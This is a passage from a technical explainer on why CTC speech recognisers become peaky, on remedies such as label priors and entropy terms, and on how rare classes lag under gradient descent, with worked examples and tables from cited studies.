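The simplest model that shows the consequences has only output biases, so it gives the same distribution in every frame. Its gradient depends on the soft alignment averaged over the frames. With five frames and a uniform start, the target for blank is initially 0.533. The model would converge to that probability if the target were fixed, but the target rises because alignments with more blanks get more weight once blank is more likely than the label a.

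If the model moved all the way to its target each time, the probability of blank would rise from 0.500 to 0.533, then to 0.573, 0.614 and 0.650. In Zeyer and colleagues' simulation it ended at 0.72. It can't exceed 0.8, because every valid alignment has at least one a in its five frames. The average valid alignment has 2.3 frames of a at the start and about 1.4 at the end.

Zeyer and colleagues prove that, from a uniform start, gradient descent on the biases always leads to peaky behaviour when one label dominates the count. They give a complete argument for two labels and sketch how to reduce larger label sets to that case.

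The feedback resembles the winner-take-all effect for single outputs, but here many alignments contribute to the same label. No alignment starts out more probable than the others, but blank gains probability because it appears in more of them than other labels do.

The bias-only model ignores its input, so it could not have found the correct timing. This leaves open whether a model that can detect which frames contain the label would behave the same way.

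### A task with a perfect solution

For the main theorem, Zeyer and colleagues designed a task that should be trivial to learn. The transcript is again the single label a. The input has two kinds of frame, each marked by its own feature. The first and last quarters are blank frames, where the right output is blank, and the middle half is label frames, where the right output is a. The shortest input the theorem covers has 16 frames, with four blank frames, eight label frames and four more blank frames.

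The network has a single layer followed by softmax. It sees one frame at a time, so it gives the same output for all frames of the same kind. Two numbers describe everything it can do: its probability of blank on blank frames and its probability of blank on label frames. It can choose them independently. With a probability of 1 on blank frames and 0 on label frames, every output is right and the loss is zero. Strictly speaking, zero loss is the limit as the weights grow without bound, but finite weights can come as close to it as we like. (A model that outputs a everywhere also has zero loss, because merging the repeated a's gives the right transcript. The loss has no preference about timing.)

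The theorem states that if this network starts with equal probabilities for both labels and the input has at least 16 frames, gradient descent leads to peaky behaviour and a 100% error rate.

The alignment counts determine the first step. With 16 frames, the soft alignment initially gives blank an average target of 0.743 on blank frames and 0.507 on label frames. For longer inputs, these averages are still above 0.74 and 0.5, respectively. The network therefore starts by moving towards blank on both kinds of frame, which is correct for blank frames but wrong for label frames.

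The push in the wrong direction is very weak at first. The 136 valid alignments contain 1,088 slots on label frames, of which blank fills 552 and the label a fills 536. With 12 frames, a would fill slightly more of the label-frame slots than blank, 236 to 232, so the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Learning the blank frames correctly makes the error on label frames worse. As the network's predictions on blank frames approach certainty, alignments in which the a's extend into those frames lose their weight. In the remaining alignments, the run of a's lies within the eight label frames, where a random run has an average length of only 3.3 frames. So if the network predicted blank with certainty on blank frames but still gave a and blank equal probability on label frames, the target for blank on label frames would be 0.583, up from 0.507. After that, the same feedback occurs as in the bias-only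 model.

The two kinds of frame don't share any parameters in this network, so an update for one kind doesn't change the output for the other. The loss still connects them, because the target at each frame depends on the model's outputs at all the other frames. With CTC, one group of inputs can therefore harm another without a shared direction in the parameters.

### Why gradient descent cannot leave the bad region

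The bad region contains every setting in which blank is more likely than the label a on both kinds of frame. The first step takes the network into this region. To leave it by small steps, the network would have to cross a boundary where the probability of blank is exactly one half on one kind of frame. Zeyer and colleagues show that the gradient pushes the network back into the region at both boundaries.

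At one boundary, the network gives blank and the label a equal probability on blank frames and favours blank on label frames. The proof groups the valid alignments by how many label frames they fill with blank. All alignments in a group have the same probability, since they differ only in which label frames are blank and in their choices on blank frames, where both outputs are equally likely. It is then enough to count how often each output appears on blank frames within each group. Blank appears more often than a in every group except one, where they tie. The target for blank on these frames is therefore above one half, and the next training step raises its probability.

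The other boundary case, where the network gives a and blank equal probability on label frames but gives blank a higher probability on blank frames, is harder to prove. The proof groups the alignments by how many blank frames they correctly fill with blank. The label a fills more of the label frames in groups where this number is low, and blank fills more where it is high. If every alignment had equal weight, blank would be ahead overall, by 552 to 536 in the case with 16 frames. The higher probability of blank on blank frames gives extra weight to the groups where blank is ahead, so blank's lead can only grow, and the target is again above one half.

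The second argument needs blank to be ahead in the equal-weight count, and that is why the theorem requires at least 16 frames.

If the network with 16 frames had started with the blank frames already learned and a probability of 0.6 for *a* on label frames, the soft alignment would have set a target above 0.6 for *a*, and training would have continued to the perfect solution. The threshold for this starting probability is about 0.57. The perfect solution is therefore stable once the network gets near it, but the uniform start is below the threshold.

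Zeyer and colleagues also simulated the case with 16 frames. The trained network gave blank a probability above 0.88 in every frame. This probably isn't the final state, because the loss along the path from the uniform start is lowest at a slightly different point, where blank has a probability of 1 on blank frames and about 0.85 on label frames. The table shows the target for blank at successive stages of training.

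| State of the network, 16 frames | Target for blank on blank frames | Target for blank on label frames |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform start | 0.743 | 0.507 |
| Certain on blank frames, undecided on label frames | 1.000 | 0.583 |
| Lowest loss in the bad region | 1.000 | 0.853 |

Training stops at 0.853 for the same reason that the bias-only model stops at 0.72. Every valid alignment contains at least one *a*, but the network can't distinguish the eight label frames from one another, so it can only give *a* the same small probability in each of them.

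### What the 100% counts

The 100% error rate is measured on the transcript. Blank is the most likely label in every frame, so the network never outputs *a*, the only label in the target, and deleting the blanks leaves an empty transcript. Its frame accuracy is 50%, because it gets every blank frame right and every label frame wrong.

These label frames make up half the input, a proportion Zeyer and colleagues chose so that neither kind of frame would be more common. The label a is at a disadvantage because of the number of valid alignments in which it appears at each frame. In real audio, silent frames often outnumber the rest, and Zeyer and colleagues expect that to add to the effect. Output biases would also add to it, because all frames share them and so receive the same push towards blank as in the bias-only model.

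The 100% error also depends on how the recogniser converts probabilities into a transcript. The theorem assumes the simplest method, which takes the most likely label in each frame. Hannun warns that this method can miss a transcript whose probability is spread over many alignments, as happens here. At the point of lowest loss in the bad region, the alignments that give "a" have a combined probability of about 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the empty transcript and 0.23 for "aa". A decoder that adds up the alignments for each transcript would therefore output the correct transcript, "a".

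So the network has learned something useful about the label frames, since it gives the label a probability of about 0.15 there and almost zero on blank frames. But that probability is too low to change the top output, as with the loan models that ranked defaulters higher but never predicted a default. The timing information is still poor because the output doesn't mark the full extent of the label.

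The theorem formalised something that members of the same group had already seen in real speech. In *CTC in the Context of Generalized Full-Sum HMM Training* (2017), Zeyer, Beck and colleagues trained networks by summing over alignments, using an older set of labels that had silence in place of blank. They argued informally that a network scores best by favouring whichever label can occur most often, and that the alignment then favours that label too. A feed-forward network, which sees only a small window of audio, also shifted towards silence, but it couldn't do so completely. Real speech has many different kinds of frame, so the complete failure in the theorem is an extreme case.

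### When every frame has its own parameters

The feed-forward network fails partly because it has to treat all label frames alike. A model that could assign the label *a* to just one of them would get the transcript right, even though its output would still be almost entirely blank. Zeyer and colleagues therefore argue that a more powerful model with access to the whole input can always learn a peaky alignment.

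A test of this idea used a "memory model", which ignores the audio and has a separate set of logits for every frame, so it can represent any alignment exactly. With 100 frames and a uniform start, the trained model still gave blank a probability above 0.93 in every frame, and the error rate was again 100%.

Li and Wang had run a similar simulation two years earlier with a different outcome. They also adjusted the outputs for each frame directly, but they started from random values and their transcripts had several labels. In what they call the suppression phase, the probability of blank rose everywhere and the probabilities of the real labels fell almost to zero. In the peaking phase that followed, each label's probability recovered in a narrow spike, and the output transcript was correct.

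Their explanation for the suppression phase is close to Zeyer and colleagues' count. CTC can be pictured as a transcript with an optional blank before, between and after the labels. A transcript of U labels has U + 1 places for a blank, so blanks occupy more than half of the 2U + 1 positions. With one label, they occupy two of the three positions, and the share of blanks in the alignment count also approaches two thirds as inputs get longer.

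The recovery has a separate cause. Outputs that change gradually from one frame to the next give some probability to wrong transcripts. Li and Wang show that a smooth bump of probability for a single "a" gives the right transcript a probability of only 81%, because it also allows readings such as two separate a's. A sharp spike avoids this, so the soft alignment is always steeper than the current output. Once blank is the most probable output in most frames, that steepening can only produce narrow spikes, not labels that spread across the frames where the sound occurs.

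The memory model would probably have recovered as well, given enough time, so the 100% error in this simulation is more likely a late stage of suppression than a permanent result. The probability of each valid alignment is a product of one probability from each frame. If all other frames stay fixed, the probability of the transcript is therefore a linear function of the probabilities at the remaining frame. A linear function has its maximum at an extreme, so either all a or all blank is at least as good at that frame as any mixture, and a state with 93% blank can't be a strict local optimum for the memory model. Training can still slow down there for a long time, especially from a uniform start, where neighbouring frames have almost the same probabilities and none has a clear lead.

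The feed-forward network can't do this because it uses the same probability in all eight label frames. The transcript's probability therefore contains powers of that shared probability up to the eighth. Such a function can peak between 0 and 1, and this one peaks at 0.853.

The suppression phase may be useful in practice. *HMM vs. CTC for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) describes mostly blank alignments as an easy optimum and credits this with helping CTC models converge when trained from scratch. Whether a network then learns to output the right labels depends on whether it can tell one label frame from another. A recurrent network can do this by using the surrounding frames, so it is more like the memory model than like the network in the theorem.

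## Peaky speech recognisers: when the peaks do harm and what removes them

Peaky CTC models can be excellent speech recognisers. In *CR-CTC*, Yao, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained a standard model on audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. It output each word piece for an average of 1.04 frames and filled the remaining frames with blanks, nearly always with a probability close to 1. Its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, was 2.5% on clean recordings and 6.0% on harder ones.

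A transcript needs the right labels in the right order, so one short spike per label is enough. A network with wide context can place that spike using the surrounding frames, which the network in the 100% error theorem doesn't receive as input.

In a simulation of a network with wide context, Zeyer and colleagues trained a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on a transcript of three labels and varied the number of frames. Every run learned the transcript perfectly. The network did not become peaky with 20 frames or fewer, but it tended to with longer inputs, which also took more training steps to learn. The alignment count alone probably doesn't explain the change. With three labels and a uniform start, the average target for blank is 0.49 for 20 frames and would still be only 0.55 for 100, so most of the difference must arise during training.

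### Why blank works better than silence

The harm also depends on where the dominant label may occur. Older speech recognisers have a silence label, which they usually allow only before and after whole words. Zeyer and colleagues compare silence with blank using the word "ping", made up of the phonemes p, ih and ng. Their example recording has 100 frames: 20 of silence, 10 of p, 30 of ih, 20 of ng and 20 more of silence.

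If silence is the dominant label, a peaky alignment has 97 frames of silence and puts the three phonemes in three consecutive frames. The vowel alone lasts 30 frames, so three consecutive frames can't include all three sounds, and at least one phoneme must appear while the speaker is saying something else. In CTC, blank can also occur between phonemes, so a peaky alignment can place each spike inside its own sound. The network then has to output blank for most of each sound, but it never has to output a phoneme at the wrong time.

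### Word and phoneme timing

Peaks cause more trouble when an application needs to know when each sound starts and ends. Subtitling and pronunciation training depend on word timings, as Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Frame-level Classifier for Word Timings with Non-peaky CTC*. A peak marks at best one moment within a sound and doesn't show how long the sound lasts.

In *LCS-CTC*, Ye, Lian and colleagues (2025) found that a plain CTC model placed phoneme boundaries an average of 147 milliseconds from their true positions on clean LibriSpeech recordings, which is longer than many phonemes last. They trained a separate network to judge which phoneme each frame matched, and used its most confident matches to restrict the alignments during CTC training. This reduced the average boundary error to 116 milliseconds. Across four LibriSpeech test sets, boundary errors fell by 17%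 to 22%, while phoneme recognition errors fell by only 2% to 11%. The separate network had learned from recordings with hand-corrected timings, so some of the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from flatter outputs.

Rough timing is good enough for some purposes. In *CTC-TTS*, Liu, Yusuyin and colleagues (2026) used CTC alignments to match text with audio when training a speech synthesiser. The labels usually came after the sound had started, so they assigned each blank to the phoneme that followed it. When the synthesiser continued a recording, its speech had a word error rate of 4.8%, compared with 5.1% when the timings came from the Montreal Forced Aligner, a standard alignment tool. With a different arrangement of the text and audio, the standard tool did better on the same task, with an error rate of 11.0% against 12.0% for CTC. The arrangement therefore affected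 the error rate far more than the precision of the timings did.

### Pronunciation scoring

A common way to score pronunciation is to find the frames where a phoneme should occur and average the logarithm of its probability over them. Suppose a correctly spoken phoneme lasts five frames, and a peaky model gives it a probability of 0.99 in one frame and 0.001 in the other four. Its score is −5.5, compared with −0.1 for a model that gives it 0.9 in every frame. A mispronounced phoneme with a probability of 0.001 in all five frames would score −6.9, so the peaky model's scores still separate the two. But if the spike for the correctly spoken phoneme falls just outside the five frames, that phoneme also scores −6.9.

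Cao and colleagues tested this on sentences read by children aged 6 to 11. They fine-tuned the same speech network with different losses and scored its outputs in three ways: using boundaries from a separate system, using the network's own best alignment, and summing over all possible alignments. The last three columns of the table give the chance that a mispronounced phoneme scores worse than a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

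| Training loss | Average blank probability | Entropy of alignments | Phoneme error rate | Separate boundaries | Own alignment | All alignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on each frame | 42.2% | 23.0 | 13.3% | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.870 |
| CTC with an entropy term | 80.1% | 34.9 | 11.5% | 0.841 | 0.864 | 0.914 |
| CTC with evenly spaced labels | 88.5% | 14.2 | 21.1% | 0.580 | 0.884 | 0.896 |
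| Standard CTC | 88.6% | 2.8 | 11.5% | 0.824 | 0.909 | 0.914 |

With separate boundaries, the model trained on individual frames did best, as expected, since its training used the same boundaries. The evenly spaced version of CTC did worst, scoring 0.580, and neither kind of peakiness explains why. Standard CTC scored 0.824, although it is just as peaky over time (in its share of blank) and much more peaky over state (in its certainty). Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to standard CTC still placing its spikes inside the right sounds, which the evenly spaced version often fails to do.

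Scoring each model at its own spikes removed most of the problem without retraining, because the damage came mainly from looking for the label in the wrong frames. The evenly spaced version rose to 0.884, and standard CTC, the peakiest model, came first with 0.909.

### Distillation from one model to another

Distillation trains a small "student" model to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". If the student has to match the teacher in every frame, blank frames can dominate the loss. A common fix is to leave out frames where the teacher's top output is blank. The distillation loss then doesn't directly teach the student when to output blank, so training usually needs the ordinary CTC loss as well.

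Hilmes, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2025), in *Analyzing the Importance of Blank for CTC-Based Knowledge Distillation*, removed the CTC loss, so that the student learned only from a teacher about eight times its size. They compared several ways of choosing frames. The table gives word error rates on two test sets, one of TED talks and one of harder LibriSpeech recordings. The first row is for a student trained with CTC and no teacher.

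| Frames used for distillation | TED talks | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| All frames | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Non-blank frames only | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| Non-blank frames and nearby blanks | 6.3% | 6.2% |

Using every frame still helped on both datasets, so the many blanks did less harm here than people usually warn. Removing all the blanks made the LibriSpeech student worse than one trained without a teacher. The best results came from keeping only the blanks within two or three frames of a non-blank label, probably because the student learns from these where labels start and end. But a random selection of blanks gave 6.4% on both datasets, so including some blanks may matter nearly as much as choosing the right ones. Hilmes and colleagues also corrected the teacher's probabilities for how common blank was, but this consistently made the results worse.

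### Dividing by a label prior

A similar correction works much better during CTC training itself. The label prior π is the model's average probability for each label across all frames. The hybrid loss, which comes from older speech recognisers, divides each probability by the prior for that label:

L = −log Σ_A Π_t p_t(A_t)/π(A_t), where π(s) = (1/T) Σ_t p_t(s).

As before, the sum covers all valid alignments A of the transcript to T frames. Dividing by the average removes the advantage of favouring one label everywhere. If a model gives the same output in every frame, each probability equals its average, so every ratio is 1 whichever label the model favours. A model can therefore lower this loss only by varying its output between frames.

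The 16-frame task from the 100% error theorem has 136 valid alignments, so any model with constant outputs has a loss of −log 136, or −4.9. (The loss can be negative because the ratios are not probabilities.) A model with perfect timing has a prior of one half for each label and a ratio of 2 for the right label in every frame, so its loss is −16 log 2, or −11.1. The hybrid loss is therefore also lower for perfect timing than for the solution that outputs the label *a* everywhere, while CTC gives both a loss of zero.

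The effect on training is easiest to follow if the prior is held constant within each gradient descent step, as is common in practice. At the start, the outputs are uniform, so the prior is the same for both labels and has no effect. The first few steps mostly raise the probability of blank on blank frames, as in CTC. Suppose this probability has reached 0.6 on blank frames but is still 0.5 on label frames, so the prior for blank is 0.55. The table shows the resulting targets for blank on label frames.

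| Loss | Current probability of blank | Target for blank |
|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid loss | 0.50 | 0.37 |

On label frames, CTC wrongly raises the probability of blank, while the hybrid loss lowers it. On blank frames, the hybrid loss sets a target of 0.78, so training improves both kinds of frame at once.

If the gradient also accounts for changes in the prior, even the first step goes in the right direction. The average gradient on blank's logit is then −0.118 on blank frames and +0.118 on label frames, compared with −0.243 and −0.007 under CTC. Zeyer and colleagues plotted the hybrid loss for this task and found only one optimum, where the timing is perfect. Their simulation reached it from the uniform start, with an error rate of 0%.

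The prior has to be estimated from the model's own outputs. If it were learned as a separate set of parameters, training could reduce the loss by lowering the prior for frequently used labels, because the loss divides by the prior. Training would then give blank a low prior exactly when it was common, which would increase its advantage.

An estimate from those outputs can still be wrong, especially if it lags behind a model that is changing quickly. Suppose a frame has a probability of 0.7 for blank and 0.3 for *a*, but the estimated prior is 0.9 for blank and 0.1 for *a*. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 0.78 for blank and 3 for *a*, so the next targets strongly favour *a*. If this happens in most frames, *a* replaces blank as the dominant label. Zeyer and colleagues saw a label other than blank take over in this way in some experiments that estimated the prior from a running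 average of recent outputs, which can be unstable early in training. Their more stable recipe computes the prior over the whole training set, then computes the soft alignments and holds them fixed while updating the model.

Another way to avoid the bad optimum is to reverse what the model predicts. A generative model gives the probability of each kind of input frame given a label, p(x|s), instead of the probability of each label given a frame. For each label, including blank, these probabilities must sum to one over all inputs, so training can't raise p(x|blank) for every frame. Raising it for label frames lowers it for blank frames.

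A generative model's first targets move each label towards the correct kind of frame, even though blank appears more often than *a* in the valid alignments. With 16 frames, 59% of blank's appearances in those alignments are on blank frames, and 66% of *a*'s appearances are on label frames. In Zeyer and colleagues' simulation, this model also reached perfect timing and a 0% error rate.

### Label priors on real speech

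*Less Peaky and More Accurate CTC Forced Alignment by Label Priors* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to forced alignment, which finds when each word or phoneme of a known transcript was spoken. The method weakens the correction by raising the prior to the power 0.3. It reduced word and phoneme boundary errors by 12% to 40% on two sets of English recordings, compared with standard CTC and a rule-based method for estimating where sounds end. It performed about as well as the Montreal Forced Aligner on conversational speech but worse on read sentences.

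The choice of network still affected alignment, which got worse when Huang and colleagues used a recurrent network or a Conformer, which combines convolution with attention over the whole recording. Wide context makes it possible to recognise a sound before or after it occurs. This lets a peaky model transcribe well, but it also means the prior can lengthen a label without putting it in the right place.

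Better timing can improve recognition when later parts of a network depend on it. *Enhancing Code-Switching ASR Leveraging Non-Peaky CTC Loss and Deep Language Posterior Injection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) deals with conversations that switch between Mandarin and English. An early layer of the network predicted the language of each frame and passed the prediction to later layers. With ordinary CTC, these predictions were isolated spikes, which showed the language boundaries poorly.

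Adding a label prior reduced the average error rate on two test sets from 25.3% to 24.3%. Raising the prior to the power 0.2 or 0.3 gave the best results. At 0.4 the error rate rose to 24.7%, and above 0.5 the model had difficulty predicting the language at all. These results and Huang and colleagues' choice of 0.3 suggest that real systems need a much weaker correction than the full one that works in the two-label example.

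### Flatter outputs and word error rates

Other remedies aim at better recognition, and we can't tell from a lower word error rate whether they improve timing. In consistency regularisation, Yao and colleagues give a network two copies of the same recording with different parts masked. An extra loss pulls the two outputs towards each other in every frame where they differ, which tends to flatten the peaks.

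They compared this method with an extra loss that encourages smoother outputs. The table shows the results on LibriSpeech. Each probability is an average over the frames where the model chose that kind of output.

| Training loss | Frames per word piece | Blank probability | Word-piece probability | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 1.04 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 2.51% | 6.02% |
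| CTC with smoothing | 4.25 | 95.4% | 90.0% | 2.32% | 5.22% |
| CTC with consistency | 1.28 | 94.2% | 89.4% | 2.12% | 4.62% |

Smoothing alone reduced errors, which supports Yao and colleagues' view that extreme peaks are partly a form of overfitting. But reducing peakiness can't explain the whole gain from consistency. Both methods reduced certainty by about the same amount, and smoothing made the labels last more than three times as long, yet consistency gave lower error rates.

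Some of the extra gain comes from learning to use context. When one copy has a masked section, the model must predict the missing labels from the surrounding speech. Excluding the masked frames from the consistency loss raised the error rate on harder recordings from 4.62% to 5.26%, almost the same as with smoothing. More masking without the consistency loss made ordinary CTC slightly worse, so the benefit came from combining masking with the consistency loss.

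Entropy regularisation acts on the alignments more directly. It adds a term to the CTC loss that rewards higher entropy over the valid alignments, so that training doesn't settle too quickly on one of them. Eom, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *AdaMER-CTC*, argue that this helps early in training but can hinder it later, when high confidence is justified. They adjust the term's weight during training to keep the entropy near a chosen level.

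On clean LibriSpeech recordings, the average word error rate over three runs was 5.86% with plain CTC, 5.28% with a fixed entropy weight and 5.13% with the adaptive weight. On harder recordings, it was 14.18%, 12.74% and 12.62%. Most of the improvement came from adding the entropy term, and adapting its weight helped only a little more. Eom and colleagues measured only recognition, so these results don't show whether timing became more accurate.

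Entropy regularisation does not improve every model. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, three fixed entropy weights gave phoneme error rates of 11.5% to 11.6%, no better than the 11.5% of standard CTC. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on large amounts of speech, while Eom and colleagues trained a small model on LibriSpeech alone. Entropy regularisation may therefore help most when a model would otherwise settle on poor alignments early in training, and do little for a model already pretrained on speech.

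## Rare classes: how a common class takes over, and when the rare one recovers

CTC models fail partly because their training data doesn't include when each sound occurs. A model can also fail on a class just because the class is rare, even when every training example has a single, correct label. The model in the 90/10 example couldn't avoid this because its only parameters were output biases. Networks that can tell the classes apart also often get every rare input wrong early in training. Most recover, though it can take a long time, and some never do.

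### When a step helps one class and hurts the other

Suppose class A is common and class B is rare. The training loss is the sum of a part from the A examples and a part from the B examples, with gradients g_A and g_B. Gradient descent with step size η moves the parameters by −η(g_A + g_B). For a small step, B's part of the loss changes by

−η g_B · (g_A + g_B) = −η ‖g_B‖² (1 + C cos α),

where α is the angle between the two gradients and C is the ratio ‖g_A‖/‖g_B‖. B's loss therefore falls only if

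1 + C cos α > 0.

The same condition applies to A, with the ratio inverted. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi, 2023) derives this condition and shows that plain gradient descent can't avoid it in general, even when the loss is convex.

An untrained model is about equally wrong on both classes, so C starts close to the ratio of their sizes. With 60 A's for every B, C is about 60 for the rare class, and cos α has to be above −1/60, so the two gradients can be at most 90.95 degrees apart. For the common class, C is 1/60 and the condition always holds. If the classes were the same size, the condition would fail only when the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions.

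Gradients from different classes often conflict. In the last layer of a network with two outputs, training on an A example raises the score of A and lowers the score of B for any input with similar features, and training on a B example does the reverse. If the model is equally wrong on all examples within each class, cos α is minus the cosine of the angle between the two classes' average feature vectors. Many networks end with ReLU activations, which are never negative, so their feature vectors are at most 90 degrees apart and the class gradients in the last layer are at least 90 degrees apart.

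### A worked example at 60 to 1

The 90/10 model learned to separate the classes once it had a feature x that was +1 for A inputs and −1 for B inputs. Suppose the feature is half as strong, so x is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and there are 60 A's for every B. A's lead over B is again b + wx, and b and w both start at zero.

If we include the constant input that goes with b, the two kinds of input are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The cosine between them is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6, so cos α is −0.6. At the start, 1 + C cos α is 1 − 36 = −35 for the rare class, so its loss rises. That loss can't start falling until C drops from 60 to 1.67. The table shows gradient descent with steps of size 1.

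| Stage | Step | Probability of A on A inputs | Probability of B on B inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rare class at its worst | about 45 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Rare class about to become correct | about 315 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The model gets every B input wrong from the first step until about step 315, while its overall accuracy is 98.4%. If the classes had been the same size, it would have classified both correctly from the first step.

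As the model becomes nearly certain of A on A inputs, the gradient from each A example shrinks. Only then do the few B examples have enough weight to move b and w toward fitting them. Peaky outputs on the common class therefore help the rare class recover.

### The drop in image networks

Francazi and colleagues tested this with photographs from CIFAR-10. They put 30,000 animal pictures in one class and 500 vehicle pictures in the other, and trained a small convolutional network with cross-entropy. Within the first pass through the data, recall (the share of a class that the model gets right) went to 1 for animals and fell to 0 for vehicles. Francazi and colleagues call this the minority initial drop, and they also found it in other networks and in problems with more than two classes.

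The network took about 2,200 steps to reach an average recall of 70% over the two classes, on a test set with equal numbers of each. The same network took about 275 steps on two easier problems, cars against trucks and deer against horses, where the ratio was 7 to 1. It therefore needed eight times as many steps when the ratio was 8.6 times as high. Francazi and colleagues expect the time needed to learn the rare class to grow in proportion to the imbalance, because the common class's gradient has to shrink by that factor first. These results fit that prediction, although the pictures and learning rates also differed.

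Counting examples gives only a rough estimate of C, because once training is under way the ratio also depends on how hard each class is. A hard class can therefore fall behind in the same way even if it isn't rare.

### Normalising each class's gradient

The simplest repair is to divide each class's gradient by its own length before adding the two together, so that C no longer matters. The parameters then move by

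−η (g_A/‖g_A‖ + g_B/‖g_B‖),

and for a small step B's loss changes by −η‖g_B‖(1 + cos α). This is negative at any imbalance unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the worked example, 1 + cos α is 0.4 for both classes, so both improve from the first step. The bias-only model is the exceptional case. Its two gradients are exactly opposite and cancel, so it stays at even odds.

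Francazi and colleagues prove that both losses keep falling under this rule if the steps are small enough. (Some of their runs used larger steps because these gave the best average recall in tuning, and the losses in those runs did not fall steadily.) On the animals and vehicles, the drop disappeared. The network reached 70% average recall in 122 steps and eventually 87.6%, while plain gradient descent reached 73.3% at best.

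### Why small batches need oversampling

The repair stops working when training computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, as most training does. When common examples outnumber rare ones 60 to 1, a batch of 128 contains about 126 common examples and 2 rare ones. The average gradient over the 126 common examples points close to the direction that the full dataset would give, but the average over the 2 rare ones can point almost anywhere, and dividing it by its length doesn't change its direction.

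Suppose a single example's gradient has random noise three times as long as the true gradient and at right angles to it. A normalised average of 126 examples then makes 97% of the progress that the true gradient would, and an average of two makes 43%. If cos α is −0.6, the rare class's own gradient moves it forward by 0.43 per unit step and the common class's gradient sets it back by 0.6 × 0.97, or 0.58, so on average the rare class's loss rises again.

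Francazi and colleagues confirmed this explanation by measuring how far each normalised gradient pointed along its full-data direction and scaling it up to compensate. The drop disappeared, but the measurement needs regular passes through all the data. Oversampling serves the same purpose with much less computation. If every batch contains equal numbers from each class, with rare examples repeated as needed, both gradients are about equally noisy. The table gives results for the animals and vehicles.

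| Method | Best average recall | Steps to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Full data, plain | 73.3% | 2,200 |
| Full data, normalised by class | 87.6% | 122 |
| Small batches, plain | 81% | 1,540 |
| Small batches, oversampled | 89.3% | 11 |
| Small batches, oversampled and normalised | 94.2% | 5 |

Normalising on top of oversampling did not always help. On a task with 100 classes, it lowered recall from 39.2% to 38.0% and slowed learning. Oversampling alone avoided the drop in every experiment.

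### Rare words and Adam

With two classes, slow progress on the rare one has little effect on the total loss. Slow progress on rare words matters more in language, because together they make up a large part of any text. The frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and divided the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam, the standard method for training language models, made progress on all ten.

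To check that rarity was responsible, they created the same imbalance in a dataset of handwritten digits. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, made by copying digits and drawing a small barcode in the corner. Gradient descent learned the original classes but made almost no progress on the new ones, which made up half of the data. Every step used the full dataset, so noisy batches can't be the cause.

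A simple calculation by Kunstner and colleagues shows where the delay comes from. Each class k has its own parameter, which should go to zero, and its own quadratic loss, weighted by the class frequency π_k. Each step of size η multiplies the parameter by 1 − ηπ_k. At η = 1, the parameter for a class with frequency 0.5 covers 99.9% of the distance to zero in ten steps, while the parameter for a class with frequency 0.0005 still has 61% of the distance left after a thousand. Larger steps don't solve the problem, because training on the common class becomes unstable well before the steps are large enough for the rare class to catch up.

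Adam divides the update to each parameter by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, so π_k largely cancels. Sign descent, a simpler related method, uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. Kunstner and colleagues analyze gradient descent and sign descent on a softmax classifier in which each class has its own single input. They prove that under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on class k after time t is proportional to 1/(π_k t), so a class a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, they prove that the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on class frequency.

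No class gets worse in that proof, because the classes share no features and so don't conflict. Rarity alone delays learning, but a rare class gets worse only if it also shares features with other classes. When Kunstner and colleagues add a bias term, which all inputs share, the loss on rare classes rises before it falls.

A model normally learns a common class faster than a rare one because the common class's examples resemble one another and their gradients add up. If every example is unrelated to every other, including those in its own class, rarity causes no delay. Each example then has the same small influence on its own parameters, and gradient descent fits all the examples equally fast.

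Adam speeds up the recovery but does not necessarily prevent the drop. In the 60 to 1 example, the gradients initially push both b and w up. Sign descent raises both equally, so B's lead over A on B inputs, 0.5w − b, falls. The recovery is much quicker because the steps don't shrink with the gradients.

Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped plain gradient descent in these experiments. Kunstner and colleagues looked mainly at training loss, because a method that can't fit rare words in training won't predict them elsewhere. They saw similar patterns on held-out text for GPT-2.

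### Why the rare class usually recovers

The common class's advantage disappears if training continues long enough and nothing limits the size of the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies linear classifiers on data that some weights classify perfectly. Scaling up such weights always makes the right answers a little more probable, so no finite weights bring the cross-entropy loss to zero. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the weights, and the probability of the right answer tends to 1 on every training example, however rare its class.

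The direction of the weights also converges to the maximum-margin solution, which separates the classes with the widest possible gap. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine this solution, and repeating one of them 60 times does not change it.

Class frequency matters less as training continues because the loss on an example approaches exp(−m), where m is the lead of the right answer over the wrong one. Sixty copies of an example multiply its loss by 60, which has the same effect as reducing m by log 60, or about 4.1. In the worked example, A's lead on A inputs ends up 4.1 greater than B's lead on B inputs. Both leads grow without limit, so this fixed difference becomes small relative to them. The bias b settles at about 2.05 while w keeps growing.

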